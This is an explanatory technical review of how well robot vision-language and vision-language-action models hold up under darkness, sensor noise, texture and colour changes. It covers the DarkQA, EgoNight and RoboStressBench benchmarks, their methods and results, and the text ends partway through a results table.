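# Robustness of embodied AI perception to low light, texture changes and colour tampering

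## How light, surfaces and colour reach a robot's vision model

Embodied AI perceives and acts in a physical or simulated place, usually through a robot with cameras. Its perception is robust if it keeps working when a scene looks different but the task and the right answer stay the same, for example after somebody switches off the lamp, changes the tablecloth or replaces a white mug with a blue one. Two kinds of model handle much of this perception. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text, and robots use it to describe scenes, answer questions or plan. A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Neither measures the strength of a lamp or the colour of a surface directly, so any estimate of them has to come from pixels.

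### What a pixel records

A pixel from a colour camera holds three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. *Multi-color balance for color constancy* (2021) gives a common formula for the value P in colour channel C:

P_C = ∫ E(λ) S(λ) R_C(λ) dλ

The sum runs over the visible wavelengths λ, from 380 to 780 nanometres. E is the spectrum of the light falling on the surface, S is the surface's reflectance (the share of light it reflects at each wavelength), and R_C is the camera's sensitivity in channel C. The camera records only the total, which doesn't separate the effect of the light from that of the surface.

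Suppose light has only three wavelengths, one for each camera channel, and the camera is equally sensitive to all three. Each channel's pixel value is then the light intensity times the surface's reflectance at that wavelength.

| Object | Reflectance (red, green, blue) | Light (red, green, blue) | Pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Reddish: 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Red | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | White: 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 |
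| White | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | Dim white: 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Dark grey | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | White: 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 |

A grey object under a reddish lamp can produce the same pixel values in a camera image as a red object under a white lamp. A white object in dim light can also produce the same values as a dark grey object in bright light.

*Boosting Illuminant Estimation in Deep Color Constancy through Enhancing Brightness Robustness* (2025) uses a fuller formula, in which reflected light has two parts. One part carries the colour of the material, while the other bounces straight off the surface, as in a highlight, and carries only the colour of the lamp. The mix depends on the viewing angle, the direction of the light and the tilt of the surface, so a glossy red mug can show a white patch that slides across it as the robot moves.

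Since infinitely many combinations of lamp and surface fit the same picture, software has to pick a likely one. *Unsupervised Learning for Color Constancy* (2017) gives the example of an image made up entirely of purple pixels, which could show a purple wall under white light or a white wall under purple light. The purple wall is more likely only because white light is more common. Other objects in a scene provide more evidence. If a wall and the paper on a desk both look red, the lamp is probably red. People correct for the colour of the light without noticing, an ability that vision scientists call constancy.

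*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 VLMs in 236 experiments on perceptual constancy of colour, size and shape, and found that performance varied widely. The best recent models do well on at least one narrow version of the problem. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) showed people and models a rendered object and asked which of two others had the same material. When the lighting differed between the reference and the candidates, the strongest model, Qwen3.8-27B, was right 79.9% of the time and people 77.3%. When the shape differed, the model fell to 74.1% and people rose to 83.1%. These were clean images of single objects on a wooden surface, which are much easier to interpret than a cluttered kitchen at night, but the results are evidence against assuming that changed light must be a special weakness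 of machines.

### From pixels to words and movements

A typical VLM has three parts, which the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists as a vision encoder, a small network that merges and converts the encoder's output, and a language model. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives figures for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Gemma 3's encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The model then averages the lists from each block of sixteen neighbouring patches, which leaves 256 lists. It converts these into visual tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the visual tokens together with the question and generates its answer piece by piece.

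Each of those tokens covers a square of 56 by 56 pixels, so a cup at the far end of a room may occupy only one or two. Other models divide images more finely. Qwen3-VL, for example, makes 784 tokens from an image of the same size, according to *VTCBench* (2025).

Low light reduces the differences between neighbouring pixels, which weakens the edges that separate a cup from a shelf. The language model must still produce an answer, and it can guess from what similar rooms usually contain. Texture, the pattern of colour and detail on a surface, can create strong edges where no object ends, or make one material look like another. Colour can cause errors through both the image and the wording of a request, because "the red cup" works only if the model uses "red" for the colour in the camera image. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that models named the same colour differently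 depending on the object, and that the choice of language model affected naming independently of visual processing.

A VLA begins in much the same way. It takes in one or more camera images, an instruction and the robot's current state, and produces a short run of consecutive movements, which *AdaVLA* (2026) calls an action chunk. *Let It Be Simple* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a vision encoder and a language model turn the images and the instruction into tokens. A smaller network then uses those tokens and the arm's position to turn random numbers into ten movements. Each movement consists of seven numbers that specify how to shift the hand, rotate it and work the gripper. In the paper's main experiments, the arm carried out all ten movements before the model received new images.

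A shadow that the model misidentifies as part of the bowl can therefore shift the grasp by a few centimetres. The model may correct the error from the next camera image, or that image may arrive after the robot has knocked the bowl over. The model usually doesn't output what it identified as the bowl, so it is hard to tell whether a failure came from perception or movement.

### Finding the cup and saying what is left of it

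Recognition means identifying the objects in a scene and their properties, such as a cup that is green and made of glass. Spatial reasoning means working out where objects are relative to each other or to the viewer, such as which is nearer, to the left or behind. It depends on recognition, because a robot must find the cup before it can work out what is to its left. When a model gives a wrong spatial answer about a dark room, it may have misjudged the layout or failed to find the objects. To find out which, a tester can ask about the objects separately, using the same image.

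*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) separates colour confusion from other errors in counting blocks. The researchers built solid objects from 10 to 15 coloured blocks, showed each from two opposite sides and asked how many blocks of each colour it contained. The VLM Qwen3.5-27B got every count right for 3.0% of the objects. When the same blocks were laid out as flat tiles, it scored 52.4%, which rose to 89.8% when gold and yellow were treated as one colour. The same change raised the score on the solid objects only to 6.0%. Confusing gold and yellow therefore accounts for most of the errors on the tiles but very few of those on the solids, where some blocks hide others and the model has to combine two views.

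The distinction matters for embodied question answering, in which a model answers questions about a place from what an agent has seen there. Meta's *OpenEQA* (2024) contains more than 1,600 such questions, including "Where did I leave my badge?" The best model at the time scored 48.5%, while people scored 85.9%. On spatial questions, the models did little better than models that received only text.

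### Accident, experiment and attack

Changes in appearance reach a robot from three sources, and each supports a different kind of conclusion. Natural changes, such as nightfall or a passing cloud, happen without anyone arranging them. They are realistic by definition, but other things can change along with the light. Between noon and night, for example, someone may draw the kitchen curtains and move the chairs. In a controlled change, a researcher alters one thing, such as the colour of a bowl, and holds the rest fixed. Any drop in performance then has a known cause, but the researcher chooses the size of the change and may choose one that no household would ever see. An adversarial change is one that someone has searched for because it makes the model fail. It proves that a failure exists but gives little evidence of how often a robot would meet it by chance. For example, a model can pass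 nearly every test with random tints and still fail nearly every time under one carefully chosen spotlight. Some researchers also sort changes by physical cause. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses material, viewpoint, lighting and geometry.

Tests also differ in what the model has to do. Questions about images are easy to run, and a wrong answer has no effect on the next question. In manipulation and navigation, each movement changes what the camera sees next, so errors can build up or cancel out. For example, a robot that mistakes a dark doorway for a wall may stay in the wrong room for the rest of the test.

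Researchers commonly test robot manipulation on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. They mostly use four suites of ten tasks each, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. A simulated Franka Panda arm works from an outside camera and a camera on its wrist, and a built-in check decides whether it has completed the task (*Encoded but Not in Control*, 2026). The success rate is the share of attempts that pass. The unaltered tasks leave little room to show improvement, since the model in *NF-VLA* (2026) completed 1,967 of 2,000 attempts, or 98.35%. This makes altered versions such as LIBERO-Plus appealing. Its 10,030 variants include changes to lighting and background textures.

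### Making a scene dark

Researchers can darken a test image in three ways, with different effects on what remains in it.

The simplest way to simulate low light is to scale the brightness of an existing image. The numbers in an ordinary image file are not proportional to light, so the software must first convert them. Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, express each value as a fraction of the maximum and raise it to the power 2.2. They then halve the result once for every step of exposure value (EV), a photographic scale on which each step down halves the light, and convert back with the power 1/2.2. After a drop of nine steps, 1/512 of the light remains, and the maximum value in an 8-bit image falls from 255 to 15. Rounding to whole numbers then loses information by reducing 256 possible levels to 16. Without rounding, a program could reverse the scaling by multiplying the values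 back up, because the ratios between pixels would be unchanged.

Re-rendering starts from a three-dimensional model of the scene. The researcher dims or removes lamps in the model, and a graphics program recomputes the image. This changes the ratios of brightness between parts of the image. With the ceiling light off, for example, the table by the window stays bright while the far corner goes black, shadows change direction, and highlights disappear. The result is closer to what happens in a house, but the method needs a full model of the room and its materials, which a photograph does not supply.

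The third way is to simulate the sensor. Photons arrive at random, so the number a pixel catches varies by about the square root of its average count. That variation is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100, and the camera's electronics add further errors. This noise makes real dark photographs grainy, and brightening them brightens the grain too. A model that copes with scaled images may therefore still fail on a real camera at night.

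### Scores without the picture

A score of 50% is well above chance on questions with four options, but no better than guessing on questions with two. Every result therefore needs a chance baseline, the score that guessing would earn. Park and colleagues put it at 33.35% for DarkQA, where the number of options varies. The baseline also affects how large a loss appears. On four-option questions, a fall from 80% to 50% removes three eighths of the raw score, but more than half of the model's margin over the 25% that guessing earns.

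Random guessing is often too low a baseline, because some answers are more common than others. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* reports that, without the images, all three models tested answered "0" to every question of one type and "3" to every question of another, scoring 51% and 43%. On a test built so that the third option was always right, one model scored 100% without an image. General knowledge helps too. *MMGist* (2026) reports that models given only the text scored 66.7% on AI2D, a widely used set of questions about diagrams.

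If a model's score holds steady as the lights go down, the model may work well on dark images, or the questions may be answerable without the image. Running the same test with no image is the obvious way to distinguish these explanations.

Robot models, like chatbots, need to be checked for how much they rely on the image. When Chen and colleagues removed the image input from one of their LIBERO policies, success on the Long suite fell from 85.2% to 31.8%, but on the Object suite it fell only from 99.6% to 96.0%. The Object suite's layouts are fixed, so the arm's own position and the task context were nearly enough. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) reports a related result for π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. The model still succeeded 93.4% of the time, against 97.2% normally, when masks that appeared or disappeared at different stages covered between a quarter and all of the object it had to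 pick up. Taking away one of its two camera views cut success to 22.7%. π0.5 plainly uses its cameras, but it hardly needed to see the object itself. If it picks up a recoloured bowl as reliably as the original, that is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise the bowl despite its new colour.

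## DarkQA and EgoNight: answering questions about dark scenes

DarkQA and *EgoNight* test how well VLMs answer questions about dark places. DarkQA takes bright still images of homes and darkens them computationally. *EgoNight* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs videos of the same walk by day and at night, using both computer graphics and real cameras. DarkQA controls the darkness more tightly, while *EgoNight* captures more of the other changes between day and night.

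Park and colleagues released DarkQA in December 2025 as *DarkEQA*, with the E standing for "embodied". The newer name suits the test better because each question concerns a single image and no agent has to move or remember anything.

### Questions about 52 homes

DarkQA's images come from 52 scenes in HM3D-Sem, a collection of 3D scans of real buildings with labelled objects. In each scene, a person steered a virtual camera through the rooms, and the researchers kept frames at a fixed interval, for example one every two seconds. This produced 3,911 frames, which are paired with about 9,400 questions in five families. The questions ask what kind of room the image shows, whether the room suits an activity such as sleeping, whether a certain object is present, what colour an object is, and which object is closest to the camera.

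A program generates both the questions and the answers from the labels and the distance from the camera to each surface. A frame with a bed counts as a bedroom, and one with a toilet or a shower counts as a bathroom. The program includes the question about the closest object only if the frame contains at least two suitable objects (walls and nearly flat things don't count) and the nearest is closer than the next by a minimum margin. The model chooses from a short list of answers and earns a point only for an exact match.

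This procedure doesn't use a VLM to write the questions, so no model is tested on questions it wrote itself. The answers come from the scan, so they don't depend on what an annotator could make out in a dark picture. But the homes are fairly predictable. Cabinets, beds, mirrors and tables make up about 53% of the labelled objects, and living rooms account for 32.4% of the correct room answers, so a model can get some answers right by guessing what is common in homes, without using the image.

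### Less light, then more noise

Each image has two dark versions at each of five levels, L1 to L5. The simpler version only reduces the light. The program raises each pixel value to the power 2.2 (gamma expansion), scales the result according to the exposure value (EV), and then reverses the gamma expansion. At L5 the scale factor is 1/512, so a white pixel drops from 255 to about 15, which is 255 × (1/512)^(1/2.2).

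| Level | Drop in EV | Light left | White pixel (originally 255) | Mid-grey pixel (originally 128) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 | 1/4 | 136 | 68 |
| L2 | 4 | 1/16 | 72 | 36 |
| L3 | 6 | 1/64 | 39 | 19 |
| L4 | 7.5 | 1/181 | 24 | 12 |
| L5 | 9 | 1/512 | 15 | 8 |

Objects that already resembled their surroundings become the hardest to distinguish. At L5, a cup with a value of 110 drops to 6.5, and the shelf behind it drops from 100 to 5.9. Both round to 6, so the edge between them disappears.

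The other version also has camera sensor noise. The program first reverses a camera's image processing, including its contrast curve, colour correction and white balance, to estimate the raw reading behind each pixel. It then adds four kinds of noise. Shot noise comes from the random arrival of photons. To simulate it, the program cuts the light by a factor between 100 and 300, draws a random photon count and multiplies the count back up. With a factor of 200, a pixel that would have caught 10,000 photons catches about 50, which typically varies by about 7, or 14%. Read noise comes from the camera's electronics and can tint the whole image. Row noise shifts all the pixels in a row together, producing horizontal bands. Quantization noise is the rounding error from turning an electrical signal into a whole number. Finally, the program rebuilds an ordinary image and darkens it by the same five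 amounts as before.

Park and colleagues say the noise depends on the level, but they give the same ranges for every level and darken the image after adding the noise. If the program follows that description, even an L1 image, which keeps a quarter of its light, has the grain of a photograph taken with 100 to 300 times less light. The noisy version would then be too harsh at the mild levels.

To check the realism of the noise, the researchers used pairs of real indoor photographs taken with an Intel RealSense camera in normal and low light. They darkened each normal photograph with and without added noise and compared the results with the real dark one. Adding noise raised a standard measure of pixel similarity from 25.39 to 26.06 decibels, or about 14% less squared error. It improved the match in grain much more, reducing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions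 are identical, from 14.8 to 3.3. This is good evidence that the simulated grain resembles that of one real camera. But the comparison did not include any questions, so it doesn't show whether a VLM makes the same mistakes on the real photographs as on the simulated ones.

### How far accuracy falls

All seven VLMs that Park and colleagues tested became less accurate as the images got darker. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the original images and at L5. "Enhanced" means that a program called DarkIR brightened and cleaned the dark image before the VLM received it. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the researchers report results only for the noisy images without enhancement.

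| Model | Original | Dark | Dark, enhanced | Dark and noisy | Dark and noisy, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 66.6 | 47.1 | 60.7 | 39.3 | 54.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 75.7 | 52.2 | 72.6 | 41.3 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.1 | 55.6 | 70.2 | 42.8 | 62.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 72.8 | 36.8 | 68.7 | 31.8 | 60.5 |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 74.8 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 37.7 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73.9 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 62.8 |
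| GPT-4o | 74.8 | – | – | 59.3 | – |

Moderate darkness alone had little effect on most models. At L2, with a sixteenth of the light left and no noise, five of the six open models lost less than one percentage point. With noise added at the same level, all six lost between 6.7 and 9.7 points. Dimming without noise caused large losses only at L4 and L5. A VLM processes pixel values, and an image that looks murky on a screen may still keep nearly all of the original differences between them.

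At L5 with noise, InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-32B scored slightly below the 33.35% expected from random guessing. Some of the models also scored below GPT-4 when it received only the question and the possible answers. GPT-4o did much better. Its margin over chance fell from 41 points to 26, so it kept about 63% of that margin, while LLaVA-OneVision kept only 19% of its own. Larger open models did not consistently do better at L5, where the larger InternVL model outscored the smaller one but the larger Qwen model did worse than its smaller counterpart.

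### "Black", "living room" and "no"

A text-only model can beat a model with an image only if the image leads to worse answers than guessing from general knowledge. Park and colleagues examined LLaVA-OneVision's answers at L5. The model answered "black" to 87.7% of the colour questions, although black was correct for only 15.0%. It also chose "living room" for 67.0% of the rooms, about twice the true share.

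"Black" is an understandable mistake. At L5 a white pixel has a value of about 15 out of 255, which most people would call black in a bright picture. To answer correctly, the model must work out that the whole scene is dark and name the colour the object would have in ordinary light, which is an extreme form of the constancy problem. GPT-4 without the image can't make this mistake, and can guess from the usual colours of beds or cabinets. Across the models, accuracy fell below the text-only baseline at L4 and L5 for colour, and at L5 for room type.

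On questions about whether an object was present, LLaVA-OneVision missed 89.36% of the objects that were there and falsely reported 4.96% of those that were absent. If half of the objects had been present, its accuracy would have been about 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. A robot with these error rates would rarely report a chair that didn't exist, but it would often miss a real one, which is the more dangerous error when the robot is about to drive across the room.

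Only the closest-object family tests spatial reasoning. Park and colleagues plot its scores but don't give the numbers. They report that scores fall steadily for most families and name only room type and colour as falling below text-only GPT-4, so the closest-object score apparently stayed at or above that baseline even at L5. This is weak evidence about spatial reasoning in the dark, because a model may be able to pick the nearest object from its size or its position near the bottom of the image. The test also has no questions about left and right or about which objects are behind others.

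### Brightening the image first

On images without noise, low-light image enhancement recovered most of the lost accuracy. At L5, DarkIR raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 52.2% to 72.6%, three points below its score on the original images. Even with only sixteen brightness levels left, the images still contained most of the information needed to answer the questions.

Noise made enhancement unreliable. For all six open models, enhancing the noisy images raised accuracy at L4 and L5 but lowered it at L1, L2 and L3. LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 58.8% at L3 and rose from 56.6% to 63.6% at L4. Every model did better on enhanced L5 images than on enhanced L3 images, even though the L3 images had eight times as much light before enhancement.

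Park and colleagues suggest that enhancement programs may be biased towards certain levels of darkness. Rounding could also contribute. A 14% variation in light becomes about 6% in the image value. For a mid-grey pixel, this is more than one unit at L3, which survives rounding, but only about half a unit at L5, where rounding often removes it. The darkest images might therefore contain less grain for DarkIR to amplify. Nobody has tested this, but a simple test would be to run the enhancement on L5 images without the rounding.

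In a later version of the paper, the researchers added three more enhancement programs, RetinexFormer, ZeroDCE and RUAS. The effect again depended on the program and the level, and none brought the models back up to their accuracy on well-lit images. A robot could be set to use enhancement only when its camera image falls below a certain brightness, but finding the right threshold would require tests with its own camera and model.

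### GPT-4o against people in the dark

Park and colleagues also applied their darkening and noise to part of OpenEQA, the test of embodied question answering. They changed only the images from each walk through a home and kept the questions, routes and viewpoints the same. GPT-4o gave free-form answers, and a language model compared each one with a reference answer.

| | Original | L2 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|
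| GPT-4o | 75.0 | 72.4 | 66.8 |
| People | 85.1 | 74.2 | 50.7 |

People outscored GPT-4o by ten points in normal light and by less than two at L2, but trailed it by sixteen at L4. GPT-4o may have received detail that people could not see. At L4, white has a value of 24, so most of the picture would look black on an ordinary monitor in a lit room. A person cannot distinguish a value of 10 from one of 12 on such a screen, but the model receives both numbers. If this explains the result, the scores partly reflect the limits of the monitor, and people might recover much of their score if they could turn up the brightness.

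GPT-4o may also have guessed better than people did. A person who sees only darkness may write that the picture is too dark, while a model can answer that the towel is probably in the bathroom and often be right. Having several images from the same walk also helps, since an object obscured by noise in one may be visible in another.

A no-image baseline would help distinguish these explanations, but Park and colleagues do not report one for this experiment. GPT-4o scored 75.0% in normal light and 66.8% at L4. If it could score 35% from the questions alone, the images added 40 points in normal light and about 32 at L4, so about 80% of their contribution remained. If it could score 60% from the questions alone, the images' contribution fell from 15 points to about 7, so less than half remained. People would also need a no-image score, from a version of the test that requires them to guess.

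The smaller loss is therefore a real result on this test, but it does not establish that GPT-4o sees better at night than people do. The researchers also don't break the results down by question type, so these numbers don't show whether spatial questions suffered more than others.

### The same walk by day and by night

DarkQA darkens every part of an image by the same factor, so it leaves out the uneven light of a desk lamp or a torch. Zhang and colleagues wanted to capture such light and still compare it with daylight. Their videos are egocentric, meaning the camera shows roughly what the person wearing it sees.

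EgoNight includes 50 pairs of computer-generated videos, each showing the same indoor scene in day and night lighting. A program generated the scenes, people tidied them up, and a virtual camera moved through each at 1.2 metres per second. The camera followed the same path in both versions, so the two videos match frame by frame. At night, some rooms have a few lamps on, while others are lit by a spotlight that imitates a torch.

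For 20 more pairs, they filmed real places in and around Sofia, including apartments, offices, grocery shops and streets. The person wearing the camera played the daytime video on a phone while filming at night, and tried to match its speed, viewpoints and actions. The night lighting included streetlights, torches and candles. Another 20 night videos come from an existing collection filmed in Oxford and have no matching daytime videos.

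The 90 night videos come with 3,658 questions of twelve types. Eight types have the same question and answer by day and by night. They cover object recognition, reading text, spatial reasoning, the order of places on a walk, navigation, counting stationary objects, actions, and oddities such as a door embedded in a wall. The other four types apply only at night and cover lighting, changes in lighting, moving objects and their number. Spatial questions use three-second clips, while navigation questions, such as how to get back to the hallway from the kitchen, use the whole video.

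GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, described each night clip and then wrote questions about it. For the eight paired question types, it drafted the answers from the matching day clip because the objects were easier to see there. Human annotators then checked every question and answer, correcting, deleting or adding to them as needed.

The Oxford videos have no daytime version, so the annotators could only ask about what they could see themselves and struggled to write difficult questions. Models scored highest on these videos, even though Zhang and colleagues consider their lighting harder than that of the other two sets.

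The drawback is that a daytime answer may depend on something that is not visible at night. In one case, a model read the price of milk as 4.20 leva in the day video but answered that the night video was too dark to tell. The scoring treats such an answer as wrong, although it may be the best one the night video allows. Zhang and colleagues report no human score on the same night videos, so the results do not separate the models' failures from questions that nobody could answer.

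### Where the night costs most

Even the best models answered fewer than a third of the night questions correctly. The answers were open-ended, so these scores are not comparable with DarkQA's multiple-choice scores.

| Model | Correct at night, all videos (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 19.0 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 18.2 |
| EgoGPT | 14.3 |
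| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 13.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B | 7.3 |

GPT-4.1 helped write the questions and judged the answers, which could have favoured its own answers. However, its scores were similar on questions whose generated answers the annotators had kept (26.7%) and on those whose answers they had rewritten or added (27.9%). EgoGPT, a model built for egocentric video, did worse than several general models.

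On questions with the same answer by day and by night, accuracy fell at night by 32.8% in the rendered videos and by 25.0% in those from Sofia, averaged over the models. Zhang and colleagues do not specify whether these are relative losses or percentage points. The models averaged about 17% on the rendered night videos, so a relative loss of 32.8% would imply about 26% by day, while a loss of 32.8 points would imply about 50%. The daytime scores appear only as averages for each question type, so the individual models cannot be ranked by how much accuracy they lost.

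At night, models lost the most accuracy on recognising objects, reading text and recalling the order of places, which were among the easier tasks by day. They lost less on navigation, counting and spotting oddities. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller drops to these questions relying more on context and on events over time. Low daytime scores are probably another reason, since a model that answers few navigation questions correctly by day has little accuracy to lose. The small drop on navigation is weak evidence of robustness, because at night the models averaged only 12% on these questions in the rendered videos, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 7%.

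In the night videos from Sofia, the models averaged 27% on spatial reasoning and 14% on object recognition, and GPT-4.1 scored 41% and 24%. The higher spatial scores are surprising because spatial reasoning depends on recognition, but the two sets of questions differ in difficulty, and some spatial answers are easy to guess. For example, in one question from the rendered videos, the correct answer for what is directly to the left of a wall with a poster is a door. EgoNight has no text-only baseline to show how many such answers a model could get without the video.

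Another example shows how a recognition failure can look like a spatial one. When asked what was on the counter beside the sink, a model answered "a frying pan" by day and "a knife block" at night. It identified the right location but named the wrong object, though one often found on kitchen counters. In DarkQA, the most common error about objects was to say they were absent. The difference may come from the form of the question, since a model can answer "no" to a yes-or-no question, while an open question prompts it to name something.

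### Recognising rooms and judging distances

Two further tasks in EgoNight do give day and night scores for each model. In one, a model receives a ten-second clip and must find the same place among ten daytime clips. A household robot that first explored a home in daylight would face a similar task after dark. In the rendered scenes, GPT-4.1 found the right place 75.6% of the time when given a daytime clip and 54.1% when given a night-time one. In the Sofia videos its score fell only from 92.5% to 84.5%. InternVL3-8B fell from 39.4% to 27.7% in the rendered scenes and from 73.9% to 56.3% in Sofia. Guessing would score 10%, so even at night the models recognised a good deal of the rooms' contents and layout.

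The other task is to estimate the distance to every pixel of a rendered image. Zhang and colleagues tested four specialised depth models and measured each one's average error as a fraction of the true distance.

| Depth model | Error by day | Error at night |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything | 0.297 | 0.302 |
| VGGTStream | 0.293 | 0.298 |
| DAC | 0.245 | 0.292 |
| UniK3D | 0.224 | 0.253 |

Night increased the error by about 2% for Depth Anything and VGGTStream, 13% for UniK3D and 19% for DAC. UniK3D was still more accurate at night than Depth Anything by day. These losses are smaller than those on most of the other tasks, perhaps because the shape of a room remains visible after its details have faded. But the results were poor even by day. An error of 0.224 is about 45 centimetres for a chair two metres away, and UniK3D placed only 28% of pixels within 25% of the true distance. A model that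 had only learned the usual shape of a room would also show small losses at night. Comparing these scores with those of a fixed, average depth map would show how much the image improved the models' estimates.

### Training on night videos

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 70% of the material and tested it on videos left out of training. Its accuracy on the real night videos rose from 16.4% to 25.6%. They then trained one part of the model at a time and compared the results on four types of question.

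| Questions | Before training (%) | Vision encoder trained (%) | Language model trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 8.4 | 34.7 | 35.9 |
| Text | 18.4 | 49.9 | 51.0 |
| Navigation | 17.9 | 19.5 | 19.9 |
| Counting | 16.6 | 16.9 | 24.3 |

The model made large gains on objects and text even when the vision encoder was unchanged. The encoder may already have passed on useful information about the dark scenes, which the language model learned to use. Or the language model may have learned which objects these scenes usually contain and how the test's answers are phrased. Testing the trained model on the daytime videos would help distinguish these explanations, since an equal gain there would suggest that it had mostly learned the test's usual objects and phrasing. Navigation barely improved whether or not the encoder changed, so better object recognition did not help the model find its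 way through the building.

### Uneven light and moving cameras

Training on rendered videos alone also raised accuracy on real ones, from 14.8% to 20.6%. Across the ten models, scores on the rendered night videos and on those from Sofia had a correlation of 0.94 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Rendered night videos are therefore useful for choosing between models. They are less reliable for predicting how much darkness lowers scores, since the average decline was larger in them, and a strong model would probably lead in both sets whatever the lighting.

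The real videos support DarkQA's main result, since accuracy also falls in real darkness and recognition suffers badly. They also suggest that DarkQA's levels are a poor guide to how much accuracy a robot would lose on an ordinary night. A real camera usually compensates for low light by lengthening the exposure or amplifying the signal, so its images may be brighter than those at L5 but grainier or more blurred. Blur matters more for a moving robot than for DarkQA's still frames. In EgoNight's rendered videos, average accuracy was 18.5% in moderate darkness, 15.9% in deeper darkness with more noise, and 13.0% in equally dark videos with motion blur.

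Lamps can also cause errors. In one EgoNight video, strong red light made two doors almost invisible, and the model left them out of its count. It might have answered better under dimmer white light. DarkQA scales brightness by a single factor, which leaves the colour and direction of the light unchanged, so it cannot produce this kind of failure.

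## RoboStressBench: lighting and surface appearance tested apart

DarkQA and EgoNight change the light but not the surfaces. RoboStressBench (Wu et al., June 2026) sorts difficult images by physical cause, so a dark room and a dark object fall into different categories. Wu and colleagues tested 16 VLMs on 7,183 questions about such images.

### Four factors from one equation

The categories come from the rendering equation, which describes how much light travels from a point on a surface to the camera:

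L_o(x, ω_o) = ∫ f_r(x, ω_i, ω_o) L_i(x, ω_i) max(0, ω_i · n) dω_i

Here x is the point, ω_o is the direction from it to the camera, and ω_i is a direction from which light arrives. L_i is the strength of that light, and f_r is how strongly the material reflects it towards the camera. The last term depends on n, the direction the surface faces, and shrinks to zero as the light nears a grazing angle. The integral adds up the light from all directions above the surface.

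RoboStressBench derives its factors from the terms of the equation: material from f_r, lighting from L_i, viewpoint from ω_o, and geometry from x and n together. Because f_r depends on direction, the material factor covers gloss and mirrors as well as paint.

The equation only partly supports this division. It covers reflection, so it has no term for light that passes through a glass. It also describes a single point, so it doesn't determine whether another object blocks the view or the edge of the picture cuts the object off. Wu and colleagues put blocked views under geometry and cropped objects under viewpoint, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the equation. Some images also belong in two categories. Glare on a steel kettle, for example, needs both a strong lamp and a shiny surface. The researchers therefore allow several labels per image, so the counts below overlap.

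| Factor | Type | What makes the image difficult | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Global overexposure | Too much light washes out most of the scene | 364 |
| Lighting | Local overexposure | Glare or a strong light bleaches part of the image | 575 |
| Lighting | Global underexposure | The whole scene is too dark | 521 |
| Lighting | Local underexposure | Shadow hides part of the scene | 319 |
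| Material | Dark | The surface absorbs most of the light and loses detail | 711 |
| Material | Low contrast | The object resembles its background | 761 |
| Material | Complex texture | A busy pattern interferes with recognition | 551 |
| Material | Transparent | The background shows through the object | 575 |
| Material | Mirror-like | Reflections give misleading evidence about what is there | 495 |

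Viewpoint covers unusual angles, cropped objects and very small ones (1,292 items). Geometry covers blocked, deformed, stacked and cluttered objects (3,327 items).

### Found, taken and edited photographs

The images come from three sources. For 2,927 items, annotators picked images that were already difficult from eight existing datasets, mostly from robotics. Another 1,660 use stock photographs from Pexels or pictures the researchers took themselves.

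The remaining 2,596 began as ordinary photographs, which the researchers altered with two image-editing models, Gemini-3-Pro-Image and Qwen-Image-Edit. One written instruction was to add light from the upper right until part of the foreground was overexposed, while preserving the rest of the scene as far as possible. Another was to cover a plain surface with a dense pattern that followed the perspective. None of the added patterns was adversarial. Annotators then checked that the intended difficulty was visible, the question still made sense and the answer was still right.

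About 61% of the items test grounding, in which the model must mark an object (3,411 items) or a place to put something (949) with a point or a box. The rest are multiple-choice questions about spatial relations (1,369), object state (633) and planning (821).

A point counts as correct if it lands on the target. The test for a box is much stricter, because the area it shares with the correct box must be at least 95% of the area the two cover together. For a cup 100 pixels wide, a box of exactly the right size fails if it sits three pixels too far to one side.

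### The same question before and after editing

The edited photographs allow a paired test, in which a model answers the same question about the original and the altered image. This removes the differences between scenes and questions that complicate most of the other comparisons.

| Model family | Correct before editing (%) | Correct after editing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5 | 36.8 |
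| Qwen3.6 | 64.3 | 40.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Molmo2 | 12.2 | 11.5 |

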